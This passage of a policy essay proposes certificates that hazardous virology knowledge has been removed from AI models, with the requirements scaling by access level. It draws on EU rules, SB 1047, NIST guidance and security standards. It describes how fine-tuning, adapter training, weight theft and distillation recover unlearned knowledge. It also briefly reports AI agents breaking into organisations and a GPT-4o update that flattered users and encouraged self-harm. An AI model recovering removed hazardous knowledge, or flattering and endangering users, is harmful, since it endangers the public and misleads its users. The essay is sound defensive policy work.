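A certificate that covers training should be worth more after a theft than one that covers only prompting. How much more depends on four quantities. Let *p* be the yearly chance that somebody steals the weights and *n* the number of years they remain worth stealing. Let *o* be the chance that the thief also gets an original version with the knowledge intact. Finally, let *r* be the chance that a thief with only the certified model manages to recover the knowledge. If *p* is the same every year and independent of earlier years, the chance that a thief ends up with the knowledge is

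[1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ] × [*o* + (1 − *o*)*r*].

Setting *r* at 1 is reasonable for a model certified only against prompting, since a few dollars' worth of fine-tuning has undone most unlearning. For a model certified against training, suppose *r* is 0.3, because seven in ten thieves would give up or lack the data. The table covers three years, and its last column assumes a 50% chance that the thief also finds the original.

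| Yearly chance of theft | Certified against prompting only | Certified against training, no original kept | Certified against training, original kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.0% | 0.9% | 1.9% |
| 5% | 14.3% | 4.3% | 9.3% |
| 10% | 27.1% | 8.1% | 17.6% |

If the yearly chance of theft is 5%, the stronger certificate reduces the exposure by ten percentage points, but keeping the original adds five back.

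Nobody has measured *p*. The feasibility scores RAND collected are for a single operation against an average technology company, and the chance that at least one operation succeeds rises with the number of attempts. Five independent operations a year, each with a 1% chance of success, would give a 4.9% chance of at least one success that year.

The assumption about *r* is the most likely to mislead. A laboratory at SL3 should stop most criminals, so whoever gets through is probably a state, which can afford a great deal of training. With *r* at 0.9 and no original kept, the exposure in the 5% row is 12.8%, hardly better than for the weaker certificate. A state also has its own virologists and may want the model for other reasons.

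The stronger certificate is more useful against a public leak than against espionage, because a leaked file reaches thousands of people with very different resources. Many of them can run a model but can't assemble a good collection of hazardous papers. The certificate would stop them, at least until someone who can posts a recovered version.

Three years may also be too long. If open models with the same hazardous knowledge appear within a year, only a theft in that first year adds much danger. The exposure in the 5% row then falls to 5% for the weaker certificate and 1.5% for the stronger one with no original kept. The stronger certificate still reduces exposure, but by far fewer percentage points than over three years.

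### Certifying again or requiring a margin

Regulators could require developers to certify a model again before widening access to it. The requirement for a closed API could then stay lenient, with stronger proof needed only before access widens. The developer would have to pay for new tests and wait for the results. The regulator would need advance notice of the change and would have to define what counts as wider access, including contracts to run the model on a customer's machines.

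The regulator also has to be willing to refuse an application. By the time a developer applies, it may have announced the new service and signed up customers, and it will press for quick approval. The regulator can resist this pressure more easily if the certificate lists the features it covers and lapses automatically when the developer adds another.

Theft of a model's weights should also trigger action on its certificate. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework*, a policy proposal from June 2026, would classify the unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident. A regulator could treat the same event as grounds for suspending a certificate. Suspension would stop people relying on the certificate and might lead the developer to warn others, but it would not make the stolen copy any safer.

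The alternative is to require a margin, so that a developer meets the requirement for the next level of access before widening access. A closed model would have to withstand the training that a fine-tuning service might offer, and a model behind a fine-tuning service would have to meet the requirement for open weights. That protection would already be in place if someone stole the weights.

The unlearning methods that researchers have tested mostly fail after brief fine-tuning, so a strict margin would block the sale of many existing closed models that rely on unlearning. It would do so because of a weakness that their customers can't exploit. It would also push developers toward data filtering. Virologists would then lose the unrestricted model that Li and colleagues want them to have, unless the developer trained a second model for them or let them look up the missing biology in a protected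 database.

In the experiments by O'Brien and colleagues, filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training. Filtering at the start therefore adds little computing, while a developer that discovers the need later has to do an entire new training run. If an unfiltered model would certainly fail the next test, and the developer would then retrain it, filtering at the start uses less computing on average whenever the chance of widening access exceeds about 1%. That comparison leaves out what customers lose when their model knows less biology, which could easily matter more.

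Computer security has a similar problem. Thiergart and colleagues concentrate on measures that take years to put in place, such as secure buildings and specialised hardware, so that laboratories can switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. A developer could prepare in the same way by filtering its data now, even if it has no plans for a fine-tuning service or an open release.

A certificate for open weights can't include a margin for wider access, because no access level lies beyond open weights. For a fine-tuning service, the margin would have to cover the release of the weights. Nobody can prove a minimum recovery cost for open weights, so the certificate could only give a measured cost and the date it was measured. A margin also does little against distillation, since the attacker trains a different model.

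Certifying again works for changes the developer chooses, because the regulator can delay the change until the results are in. The regulator can't delay a theft, so any protection has to be in place beforehand, and its burden is easier to justify for a laboratory at SL3 than for one at SL4. Where a full margin is too burdensome, requiring closed developers to run the fine-tuning attacks, even if they don't have to pass, would at least replace the guess at *r* with a measurement and show which models most need better protection against theft.

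## Do existing rules ask for more as access widens?

The European Union has come closest to turning the three-part argument into a rule. In July 2025 the European Commission published a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, with a chapter on safety and security for the most capable models (available online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*). Measure 5.1 requires safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)". Developers have to decide what is sufficient by "taking into account the model's release and distribution strategy".

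Measure 5.1 seems to let a developer with a closed API concentrate on jailbreaks, while one that sells fine-tuning or publishes weights must also deal with fine-tuning attacks. But the measure is about risk, which a developer can reduce without removing any knowledge. For example, the developer could leave all the virology in a closed model and rely on input filters, which would support a service certificate but not a model certificate.

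The Code's examples of safeguards include filtering prompts and replies, training a model to refuse, and withholding the weights at first. The list is open-ended but doesn't mention unlearning. It does mention data filtering, but that example concerns bad habits a model might pick up, such as written reasoning that doesn't match how it reached its answer. Elsewhere the Code encourages methods that reduce biosecurity risks without unduly reducing useful biomedical abilities. RMU does poorly by that standard because it also removed introductory virology.

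### Legal force and testing duties

The Code is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is binding. The Act requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk, and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is in this class. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, developers who follow the Code are presumed to comply with the Act, while others must show compliance in their own way. Meta declined to sign the Code, while OpenAI, Google, Mistral and Anthropic expressed support.

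CSET also notes that developers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, although they have to set the limit in advance. Under Measure 4.1, they define measurable tiers of capability and add a safety margin. The margin has to allow for weak testing, attackers who get around the safeguards, and changes in the sources of risk. An appendix lists release strategies and vulnerability to theft among those sources. A regulator could therefore argue that a developer planning to sell fine-tuning next year should account for that in the margin now.

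The Code does not specify how large the margin must be. If a developer's limit is 35% on the WMDP biology questions and the best attack reaches 33%, Measure 4.1 does not settle whether a margin of two percentage points is enough.

Appendix 3, on testing, is more useful for a certificate. Developers have to match the abilities of the attackers in their own risk scenarios, and the listed methods include fine-tuning. They also have to test safeguards under attack, and the more their safety case depends on a safeguard, the more deeply they have to test it. A developer who argued that an open model was safe because of unlearning would therefore have to test the unlearning against serious attacks. Testers should get access to gradients, internal activations and the model version with the fewest safeguards, where appropriate. The Code suggests that at least 20 business days is enough time to test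 for most risks.

This comes close to requiring developers to test closed models with fine-tuning attacks, as an early warning of what untried prompts might extract. But the developer writes the risk scenarios, and if the only attackers in them are API customers, it can argue that testing with prompt attacks matches those customers' abilities.

A developer can also skip some of this work by showing that a new model is as safe as an earlier one. The new model must score no higher on tests of general and hazardous capabilities, and the developer must know of no difference in safeguards that would materially raise the risk. Comparing scores can't distinguish an unlearned model from a filtered one, since both may score near chance before an attack. Only the safeguards condition could separate them, and it depends on what the developer knows. A developer that has never fine-tuned the unlearned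 model may not know how quickly the knowledge returns.

### Widening access after the first release

The AI Act attaches its main duties to placing a model on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time. For the developer who offers a model through an API in January and publishes its weights in June, it is unclear whether the June release counts. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission reads the Act, treat a model as the same model throughout its development, availability and use (July 2025 text, reproduced by the trade site PPC Land, 2025). This suggests that the model was first made available in January. But the guidelines also list a first upload for public download as an example of placing a model on the market, alongside a first release through an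 API.

Measure 7.6 is a clearer basis for asking more of developers as access widens. A developer must update its report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, when something materially undermines its case that the risks are acceptable. One example is a material change in the model's "affordances", roughly what its setting allows it to do. The appendix on sources of risk lists release strategies under "Model affordances and other systemic risk sources", so publishing the weights should count as such a change, although a developer could argue that a release strategy is one of the "other" sources.

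The timing of the update is also open to argument. If the update follows from a deliberate change to a model, the developer must finish a full new assessment before offering the changed version. Publishing the same weights that run behind the API changes who holds the model but not the model, so a developer who read this rule literally could publish first and update the report within what the Code calls a reasonable time. By then, thousands of people might have the file.

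I think the AI Office should reject that reading, since the Code tells developers to interpret its measures in light of their purpose. Developers can also prevent the problem themselves, because they already have to list foreseeable conditions under which their safety case would fail. A developer whose safety case relies on resistance to prompting could list any release of the weights as one of those conditions. That would come close to a certificate that lapses when access widens, though the developer would choose the conditions.

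### Enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Models on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

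The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. They covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their safety duties. Mätzler's firm represents AI developers before the Office, so this account is first-hand but comes from an interested party.

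Later requests followed that summer's incidents, in which AI agents broke into outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, listing security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred and how they had changed their practices.

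None of these accounts mentions tests of fine-tuning attacks, though external evaluation and risk assessment could include them. They also don't describe any ruling on what Measure 5.1 requires for a particular kind of release. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) gives detailed guidance on a different part of the chapter, which covers who inside a company is responsible for managing risk. Similar guidance on Measure 5.1 would be far more useful for a certificate.

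The AI Office may also lack the staff to check technical claims. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had called for an AI safety unit of 100. An open letter that Uuk describes objects that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and asks the EU to build the capacity to verify them. The outside tests of TAR support that objection.

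In September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). This is a powerful threat for a closed API, because the developer can switch the model off, but a much weaker one for open weights, because nobody can recall downloaded copies.

### Two attempts to set a limit on training

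Legislators have twice tried to specify how much additional training makes someone else responsible for a model. The resulting figures serve a different purpose from the attack budgets a certificate needs, though they look similar.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified model, with a provider's duties, if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. The Commission set the threshold relative to the original training because training on the same amount of text takes more computing on a larger model. It expects few modifications to reach the threshold today and describes the rule as forward-looking.

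California's SB 1047 used a fixed figure instead. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month. It would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms from these models and modified versions of them, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. A fine-tuned version would have counted as a new model only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. The original developer would have stayed responsible for versions below that level.

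The table compares these limits with the longest fine-tuning attack on the filtered *Deep Ignorance* models, which have 6.9 billion weights. The attack's compute is estimated at the usual six operations per weight per token. Neither rule applies to models this small, so the comparison shows only the scale.

| Amount of training | Operations | Multiple of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| The attack, 305 million tokens | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | 1 |
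| A third of the model's original training | 7.6 × 10²¹ | 600 |
| EU threshold for a systemic-risk model if the original figure is unknown | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 260,000 |
| SB 1047 | 3 × 10²⁵ | 2.4 million |

No developer could certify that removed knowledge would stay inaccessible through that much training, since a clean baseline could learn the subject with far less. The thresholds are more useful for deciding who is responsible for an attack that takes little compute. Under SB 1047, the original developer would clearly have been responsible. The EU guidelines imply something similar, because they justify the one-third threshold partly on the grounds that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how larger modifications will change the risk. Smaller modifications, including every attack that has undone unlearning, are presumably foreseeable.

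A relative threshold is also poorly suited to knowledge recovery. The amount of text needed to restore a model's knowledge of virology doesn't necessarily grow with the rest of its training data, so the same attack is a smaller share of the total for a model trained on more text. The guidelines leave some room for this by treating a significant change in systemic risk as the real test. But the Commission's *General FAQ* summarizes the rule as applying "specifically when" the modification exceeds one third. Someone who posted a model with its virology restored from 128 examples might be a provider under the guidelines but not under the FAQ. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

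The law firm Orrick points out in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) that the guidelines don't specify whether a modifier's successive changes add up towards the threshold. If they don't, a customer could fine-tune indefinitely in small steps without reaching it. Even if they do, the threshold is hard to reach, since the chain of daily jobs imagined earlier would need two years to reach a third of the *Deep Ignorance* models' training data.

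The guidelines treat control of the weights as an important factor in deciding who has modified a model, and give fine-tuning through an API as the example. A provider that runs the training and keeps the weights may therefore remain responsible for its customers' versions. A certificate should assign responsibility the same way.

### American guidance and developers' own rules

The American standards agency NIST took much the same view of access in its draft guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1). The first draft, from July 2024, warns that offering fine-tuning through an API limits a developer's options for preventing jailbreaks, and that sharing weights limits its options for monitoring and responding to misuse. It recommends assessing the risk before deployment and leaving a safety margin. The second draft, from January 2025, gives more attention to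 open models and marginal risk. The guidance is voluntary, and organisations set their own risk tolerance.

California replaced SB 1047 with a narrower law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but not to show that a model withstands any particular attack. A commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu, *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), notes that SB 53 counts later retraining toward a model's total computing. This count determines which developers the law covers, but it doesn't test how much retraining a safeguard can withstand. The commentary also reports that an Illinois law names development as a trigger for regulation, although the main disclosure duties in these state laws still begin at deployment.

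Because so much is left to developers, their own frameworks strongly affect what they release. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 commits the company not to release a model it rates as high risk until safeguards reduce that risk. Google DeepMind's framework links dangerous capabilities to stronger protection for the weights, because anyone who obtains them can remove most safeguards. Publishing the weights of such a model would defeat that protection. OpenAI went further in one case by fine-tuning gpt-oss to be dangerous before deciding to publish it.

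These policies make open release depend on how capable a model is. Unlearning could bring a model's measured capability below the limit, so the result depends on whether the developer measures before or after attacking the model to recover the removed knowledge. A framework that doesn't specify in advance which measurement counts would let a developer choose the lower one.

### Where open models face lighter duties

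Parts of the EU rules become less demanding when a developer publishes a model's weights. Under Commitment 6 of the Code, developers have to protect a model against theft "until its parameters are made publicly available for download or securely deleted". This is sensible, because guarding against theft serves no purpose once anyone can download the weights. But the protection that security measures provided then has to come from the model itself, and the Code sets no higher standard at that point beyond Measure 5.1.

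Commitment 6 also exempts a closed model whose capabilities are inferior to those of at least one open model, on the reasoning that a thief would gain little. That holds if the open model is at least as dangerous, but the exemption refers to capabilities in general, not hazardous ones specifically. Suppose the best open model was trained on filtered data and has little capability in virology, while a slightly weaker closed model overall has a great deal. If the AI Office compared the two on general ability, the closed model would be exempt from the security duty even though stealing it would add real danger. Data filtering in open models makes this situation more likely. Comparing models separately on each hazard would avoid it.

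The AI Act itself gives open-source models a broader exemption. Their developers don't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, and developers outside the EU don't have to appoint a representative there. Open-source developers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't apply if the model poses systemic risk, so the most capable open models face the same duties as closed ones.

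The Act gives two reasons, both quoted in the guidelines: open-source models contribute to research and economic growth, and publishing the weights, architecture and instructions for use already provides a high level of transparency. The transparency argument partly holds for a certificate, because anyone can run fine-tuning attacks on an open model without permission, whereas outside evaluators of closed models can often only prompt them. But the documentation that the Act waives covers the training process and test results. Without it, an outsider may not know which documents the developer filtered out or what would make a fair clean baseline.

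The computing threshold creates a further gap. A model trained with less than 10²⁵ operations normally keeps the exemption, regardless of what information about viruses it contains. A small model is less able to help with the reasoning an attack requires, which is a fair argument for exempting it, but it may still contain hazardous facts. The Commission can designate a smaller model as having systemic risk, though only if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

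The exemption requires a licence that lets people use, modify and redistribute the model freely. The guidelines allow checks on who downloads the model and proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses. Neither provides much protection against recovery, because a verified user may pass the file to people nobody has checked, and somebody planning an attack is unlikely to respect the licence.

The American government has given broader reasons for favouring open weights. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, argues that open models let start-ups avoid depending on one supplier, let organisations keep sensitive data in-house, and support academic research. It also says there is strategic value in American models becoming global standards, and it leaves developers to decide whether to publish their weights.

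A rule that binds only domestic developers leaves foreign weights online. Chang (2026) reports in *EU eyes AI defense as it tests China's open-weight models* that the EU is already testing Chinese models to learn what they can and can't do. The availability of foreign weights weakens the case for blocking a model that adds nothing to what is public, but it doesn't justify waiving the tests that would show whether the model adds something.

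### The missing attack family, budget and threshold

None of these texts contains the information needed to fill in a knowledge-removal certificate. They cover parts of it in different ways.

| Text | Attack family | Attack budget | Threshold for recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Fine-tuning and jailbreaking, as examples | Enough to match the attackers in the developer's scenarios | The developer's own tiers, plus a margin |
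| Commission guidelines | Any modification | A third of the original computing, to decide who is responsible | None |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Modified versions in general | 3 × 10²⁵ operations and $10 million, to decide who is responsible | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm |
| NIST AI 800-1 (draft) | Misuse in general, including after fine-tuning | None | The organisation's own tolerance |

There are good reasons to leave technical details out of a law. A fixed list of attacks would have become outdated several times since 2024, and publishing the required amount of testing would tell attackers how much effort they had to exceed. The Code relies instead on the phrase "state of the art", a standard meant to rise as research improves. But two competent developers could read the same measures and test an unlearned model very differently, one with 100 prompts and the other with 10,000 steps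 of fine-tuning. Both could describe their safeguards as appropriate, and a regulator would have no agreed figure to use against either claim.

The Code describes one kind of attacker in detail, which shows that a more precise rule is possible. For weight theft, developers have to consider outside groups roughly equivalent to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals. These groups have no existing access to the company and spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. The Code has no similar description of someone who downloads the weights legally and tries to recover the knowledge the developer removed.

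## How could a standard scale with the access granted?

Computer security already has standards that scale with what an attacker can reach. FIPS 140-3, an American standard for encryption equipment, has levels for settings ranging from guarded buildings to completely unprotected places. Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating computing products, grades each one by the resources an attacker needs to break it. Neither covers a model's knowledge, but a knowledge-removal standard could borrow much from both.

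### Physical protection in FIPS 140-3

FIPS 140-3 covers cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data and holds the secret keys. The table is based on a summary by the testing laboratory atsec (2019).

| Level | Physical protection |
|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade parts |
| 2 | An opaque cover, and visible evidence of any tampering |
| 3 | The device detects an opened cover or door and responds |
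| 4 | The device detects tampering anywhere on its enclosure and responds |

The module typically responds by erasing the keys. According to NIST's *Revised Draft FIPS 140-3* (2009), an early version that was later retired, Level 1 suits places where other controls already protect the module, and Level 4 suits places with no physical protection. But ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025), the newest edition of the international standard behind FIPS 140-3, uses the same cryptographic techniques at all four levels.

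A closed API resembles Level 1, because the provider's servers supply protection that the model itself lacks. Open weights resemble Level 4. The hazardous knowledge is the same in both cases, just as the encryption is the same at both levels, but open weights allow a larger family of attacks.

NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019) requires a module's security level to suit where the module will operate and what it will do. The manufacturer takes the module to an independent accredited laboratory, which tests it in eleven areas, such as physical security and how operators prove their identity. A joint American and Canadian programme then reviews the results and adds the module to a public database, according to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Standards*. A module can have a different level in each area. Separate levels would be useful for models too, since a service can reveal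 token probabilities without letting users train the model.

The comparison fails at Levels 3 and 4, which matter most for open weights. A device can erase its keys when its sensors detect an intrusion, but a file of weights has no sensors, and an attacker can make as many copies as needed. The 2009 draft limited software-only modules to Level 2 because some areas had no higher level for software. A downloadable model is also only software, so under that rule it could never reach the level required in an unprotected place. The consequences of failure also differ, since the owner of a stolen key can replace it, but nobody can change the flu answer after it gets out.

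### Grading attackers in Common Criteria

*CEM:2022* (2022), the Common Criteria evaluation method, scores each attack on five factors and adds up the points. The last two columns of the table are rough estimates for two attacks on a downloaded model. In one, somebody fine-tunes an RMU-treated model on ten unrelated examples, as Łucki and colleagues did. In the other, a team of machine-learning experts and virologists spends two months and a million dollars.

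| Factor | Fewest points | Most points | Ten examples | Expert team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 (up to a day) | 19 (over six months) | 0 | 7 |
| Expertise | 0 (none) | 8 (experts in several fields) | 3 | 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public) | 11 (known to a few individuals) | 0 | 0 |
| Opportunity | 0 (unlimited access) | 10 (a month or more of access, or 100 samples) | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | 0 (standard) | 9 (several kinds of bespoke equipment) | 0 | 7 |
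| Total | 0 | 57 | 3 | 22 |

The developer claims one of five grades, VAN.1 to VAN.5, to match the attackers it expects. The evaluator then looks for a successful attack that needs too few points for that grade, and finding one fails the product. VAN.5 requires all successful attacks to need at least 25 points, while a successful attack that needs fewer than 10 rules out every grade. The RMU-treated model would therefore get no grade. A model that only the expert team could break would earn VAN.4.

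Publishing a model's weights removes most of an attack's points for knowledge and opportunity, which together can be worth 21. An attack that scored 25 against a closed model could score as little as 4 once anyone can download the model.

Common Criteria also contains the core of the three-part argument. An attack doesn't count against a product if the product's surroundings make it impossible, just as restricting physical access can rule out tampering. An evaluator could exclude fine-tuning attacks on a closed API model for the same reason. But Common Criteria also requires evaluators to report residual vulnerabilities, which are known weaknesses that the assumed attacker can't exploit in that setting. If a closed model's certificate listed its fine-tuning results as residual vulnerabilities, the regulator would already have them when the developer applied to sell fine-tuning.

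The points themselves fit models less well. None of the factors covers training data, which may be the most expensive part of an attack on a filtered model. Copying is another problem because people can share a recovered model, whereas someone following published instructions for breaking a smart card still needs the card. Common Criteria says its values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for each technology.

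At the two lowest grades, evaluators also don't have to search conference papers for known attacks. Most known attacks on unlearning come from research papers, so a standard for models should require that search at every grade.

### An illustrative standard

The next table shows an illustrative standard that no regulator has proposed. Scores are the percentage of correct answers on 2,000 multiple-choice questions about the hazardous subject, where guessing scores 25%. A fuller version would add open-ended questions with their own pass mark.

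| Access level | Attack family | Attack budget | Comparison model | Pass mark | What voids the certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Every kind of prompt the interface accepts | 100,000 queries | Clean baseline, same prompts | At most 40%, and at most 5 points above the baseline | Any new interface feature |
| Adapter training | Prompting after training any adapter on sale | All the training a customer can buy, here 500 million tokens | Clean baseline, same training | As above | A higher limit or a new training method |
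| Full training | As above, with all the weights and from every checkpoint on sale | As above | As above | As above | As above, or a new checkpoint |
| Open weights | All of the above, plus direct edits, rescaled weights and methods that outside experts choose | $50,000, including data | Clean baseline, same attacks | No attack within budget exceeds 40%, and recovery costs at least 90% as much as teaching the baseline | Any cheaper attack |

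Every certificate would also lapse after a year, or as soon as somebody published an attack that beat the pass mark.

Expiry is normal in computer security. NIST scheduled certificates under the previous version, FIPS 140-2, to move to a historical list after September 21, 2026. According to atsec (2024), Common Criteria stopped accepting new evaluations under its old rules after June 30, 2024, except for one type of evaluation.

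The questions must be secret, because otherwise developers can fit their methods to the test. Thaker and colleagues surveyed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 82% relied on set questions about what the model should forget and keep, and that almost half used one of just five benchmarks. They then broke several methods without any adversarial prompts, using questions an ordinary user might ask. The prompting level must therefore include plain questions, especially ones that combine hazardous and harmless subjects.

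The 5-point allowance accounts for sampling error. When two models each score about 30% on 2,000 questions, the difference between their scores has a 95% margin of error of about 2.8 points. If the measured gap is 2 points, the true gap is therefore very unlikely to exceed 5. Reporting the best of many attacks would inflate the result, so the auditor should pick the strongest attack with one set of questions and measure it with another.

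For prompts that supply hazardous documents, only the comparison with the baseline applies.

The developer would also have to show that the released model is still useful. Hossain and colleagues found that when tampering cut a model's score on one general knowledge test by at least 10%, its scores on four other tests, including tests of mathematics and coding, fell by as much in 79% to 89% of cases. One broad test may therefore be enough to catch a developer who has simply broken the model.

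### A certificate for a hypothetical 7B model

Suppose a developer applies an unlearning method like RMU to a model with 7 billion weights that has learned hazardous virology. The developer also trains a version of the model on filtered data as the clean baseline. All the numbers are invented.

| Test | Unlearned model | Clean baseline | Difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions without an attack | 27% | 27% | 0 | For reference |
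| Best prompt attack | 31% | 29% | 2 | Pass |
| Best prompt attack that supplies hazardous papers | 70% | 71% | −1 | Pass |
| Adapter training on 50,000 tokens of unrelated text | 54% | 28% | 26 | Fail |
| Adapter training on 500 million tokens of hazardous text | 66% | 38% | 28 | Fail |

The model earns a certificate for prompting but not for adapter training. The certificate might read:

> Across twelve kinds of prompt and 100,000 queries, this model scored at most 31% on secret virology questions, compared with 29% for a clean baseline. Prompts that supplied hazardous papers gave it no advantage over the baseline. This certificate covers text-only access for one year. A vulnerability remains, because training an adapter on 50,000 tokens of unrelated text raises the score to 54%.

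Those 50,000 tokens would cost 40 cents at the old Gemini 1.5 Flash price, so no useful limit on training could rule out the attack. The developer could keep the model behind a closed API, or repeat unlearning after each customer's training and have an auditor test that procedure.

It could also sell training on the filtered version, whose score stayed below 40% after 500 million tokens of training. But the margin was only two points, about the sampling error for a single score, so the auditor would need to test it on more questions before certifying it.

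### Services designed to stay below a boundary

Levels give providers a reason to design services that fall just below the next level. For example, a provider could learn a short list of numbers from a customer's examples and place it in front of every prompt. The model's weights wouldn't change, so the provider could claim that it sold only prompting. The standard can prevent this by counting as training any process that uses a customer's data to adjust numbers the model then uses.

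Providers gain less from staying just below a limit on training, because the attack budget in the illustrative standard is whatever the service allows. A provider that cuts its limit from 500 million tokens to 499 million has to pass a test with 499 million.

Common Criteria softens its boundaries by letting evaluators use values between those in its table. For instance, an attack that needs twenty samples of a product can score anything from 1 to 4 points for opportunity. Intermediate values wouldn't help much with the step from prompting to training, because the sharp boundary there reflects a jump in the hypothetical model's score, from 31% under the best prompt attack to 54% after 40 cents' worth of training.

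A continuous scale would avoid levels. The auditor would estimate the cost of the cheapest attack that a service permits, and the regulator would set a minimum cost. A recovery cost of $900 or $90,000 is much more informative than a pass or a fail.

A cost in dollars doesn't capture access well. A customer who can only send prompts can't buy a training run on the provider's copy, however much money they have. The cost of a successful prompt attack may also depend on a jailbreak that nobody has found yet, which an auditor can't price. And if the price of computing halved every two years, an attack that needed $40,000 of computing would need only $10,000 four years later, even though the model hadn't changed. It makes more sense to use access levels to decide which attacks the auditor runs, and to report the cost of any attack that involves training.

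### Hazard and the number of users

A standard based only on access would wrongly treat all hazardous knowledge alike. By contrast, the levels in FIPS 140-3 also account for the value of the data, which ranges from routine administrative records to data that protects lives. NIST's stated goal is to make any attack take more resources than its result would be worth.

In a standard for models, the hazard should likewise determine the questions, the pass mark and the minimum recovery cost, while the access granted should determine which attacks to test. A 0.1% chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people and a 10% chance of one that kills 100 both amount to ten expected deaths. If a model could help someone start a pandemic, a very low chance that the removed knowledge can be recovered may still be too high, even behind a closed API. NIST's comparison of cost and payoff is harder to apply here,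 because someone who wants to kill many people isn't looking for a profit.

A closed model can also do more harm than an open one because more people use it. Suppose a closed service has 100 million users, one in a million tries to misuse it, and each attempt has a 1% chance of success. There would be 100 attempts and one expected success. If an open model had a million users and the same share of attackers, there would be one attempt. Even with a 50% chance of success, that gives 0.5 expected successes.

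This is a good reason to set a stricter pass mark for popular services, but it applies mainly to people who misuse whatever model they already have. Someone who has planned a biological attack for months can look for the most helpful model, so an obscure open model could be just as dangerous as a popular closed one.

A closed provider can also correct its mistakes. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* gives the example of an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Outside evaluators found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI couldn't do the same for downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, which the paper reports had over 3 million downloads a month.

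### Could any open-weight model pass?

In the strictest row of the illustrative standard, developers have much more control over the 90% condition than over the $50,000 minimum. A developer that filters its data well can expect recovery to cost about as much as teaching the clean baseline, which satisfies the 90% condition. But if teaching the baseline costs only $20,000, a model with every trace of the knowledge removed would normally still fail the $50,000 minimum. More capable models may need less data to learn a subject, so the minimum could become a ban on capable open models, including those whose developers had done everything possible. Lowering it would help these models pass, but even $50,000 is far below the million-dollar budget that OpenAI assumed for an attacker.

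A ban would have drawbacks. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* credits the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 with enabling independent safety research on a model close to the frontier, and lists decentralisation of power as a benefit of open weights. A ban would also leave start-ups more dependent on a few suppliers, which is one of the White House's arguments for open weights.

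The cost of testing could also favour large companies. Hossain and colleagues ran nine attacks with 40 combinations of settings each, for a total of 360 runs. If every run cost as much as the longest attack on the filtered *Deep Ignorance* models, about $136, the same testing would cost roughly $49,000 for a 7B model and perhaps ten times that for a 70B model. Many runs would be shorter, but these figures exclude the outside experts' time.

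A regulator could reduce these burdens by paying for the tests. When even a clean baseline can't meet the minimum recovery cost, it could waive that requirement and judge the release by how much danger it adds to what is already public. The developer could also help by offering partial access first and watching for unexpected uses before publishing the weights. Lending the weights to approved laboratories during that time would let some of the safety research go ahead, though start-ups would still have to wait.

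None of this helps a developer if the model would add serious danger and the removed knowledge is easy to recover. The standard would stop that model from becoming public, as it should. Opponents of the requirement would have a stronger case if they could show that the danger is small, which depends on the hazard and not on how well the developer removed the knowledge.

### Three alternatives

A regulator could replace the scaled standard with a simpler rule. The table applies each option to the hypothetical unlearned model.

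| Rule | Behind a closed API | With its weights published |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled standard | Passes | Fails |
| One strict standard for all models | Fails | Fails |
| Capability cap for open weights, with no removal certificate | Passes at the prompting level | Allowed only if its score after attack is below the cap |
| Certificate for the service alone | Passes if the filters and monitoring work | Nothing to certify |

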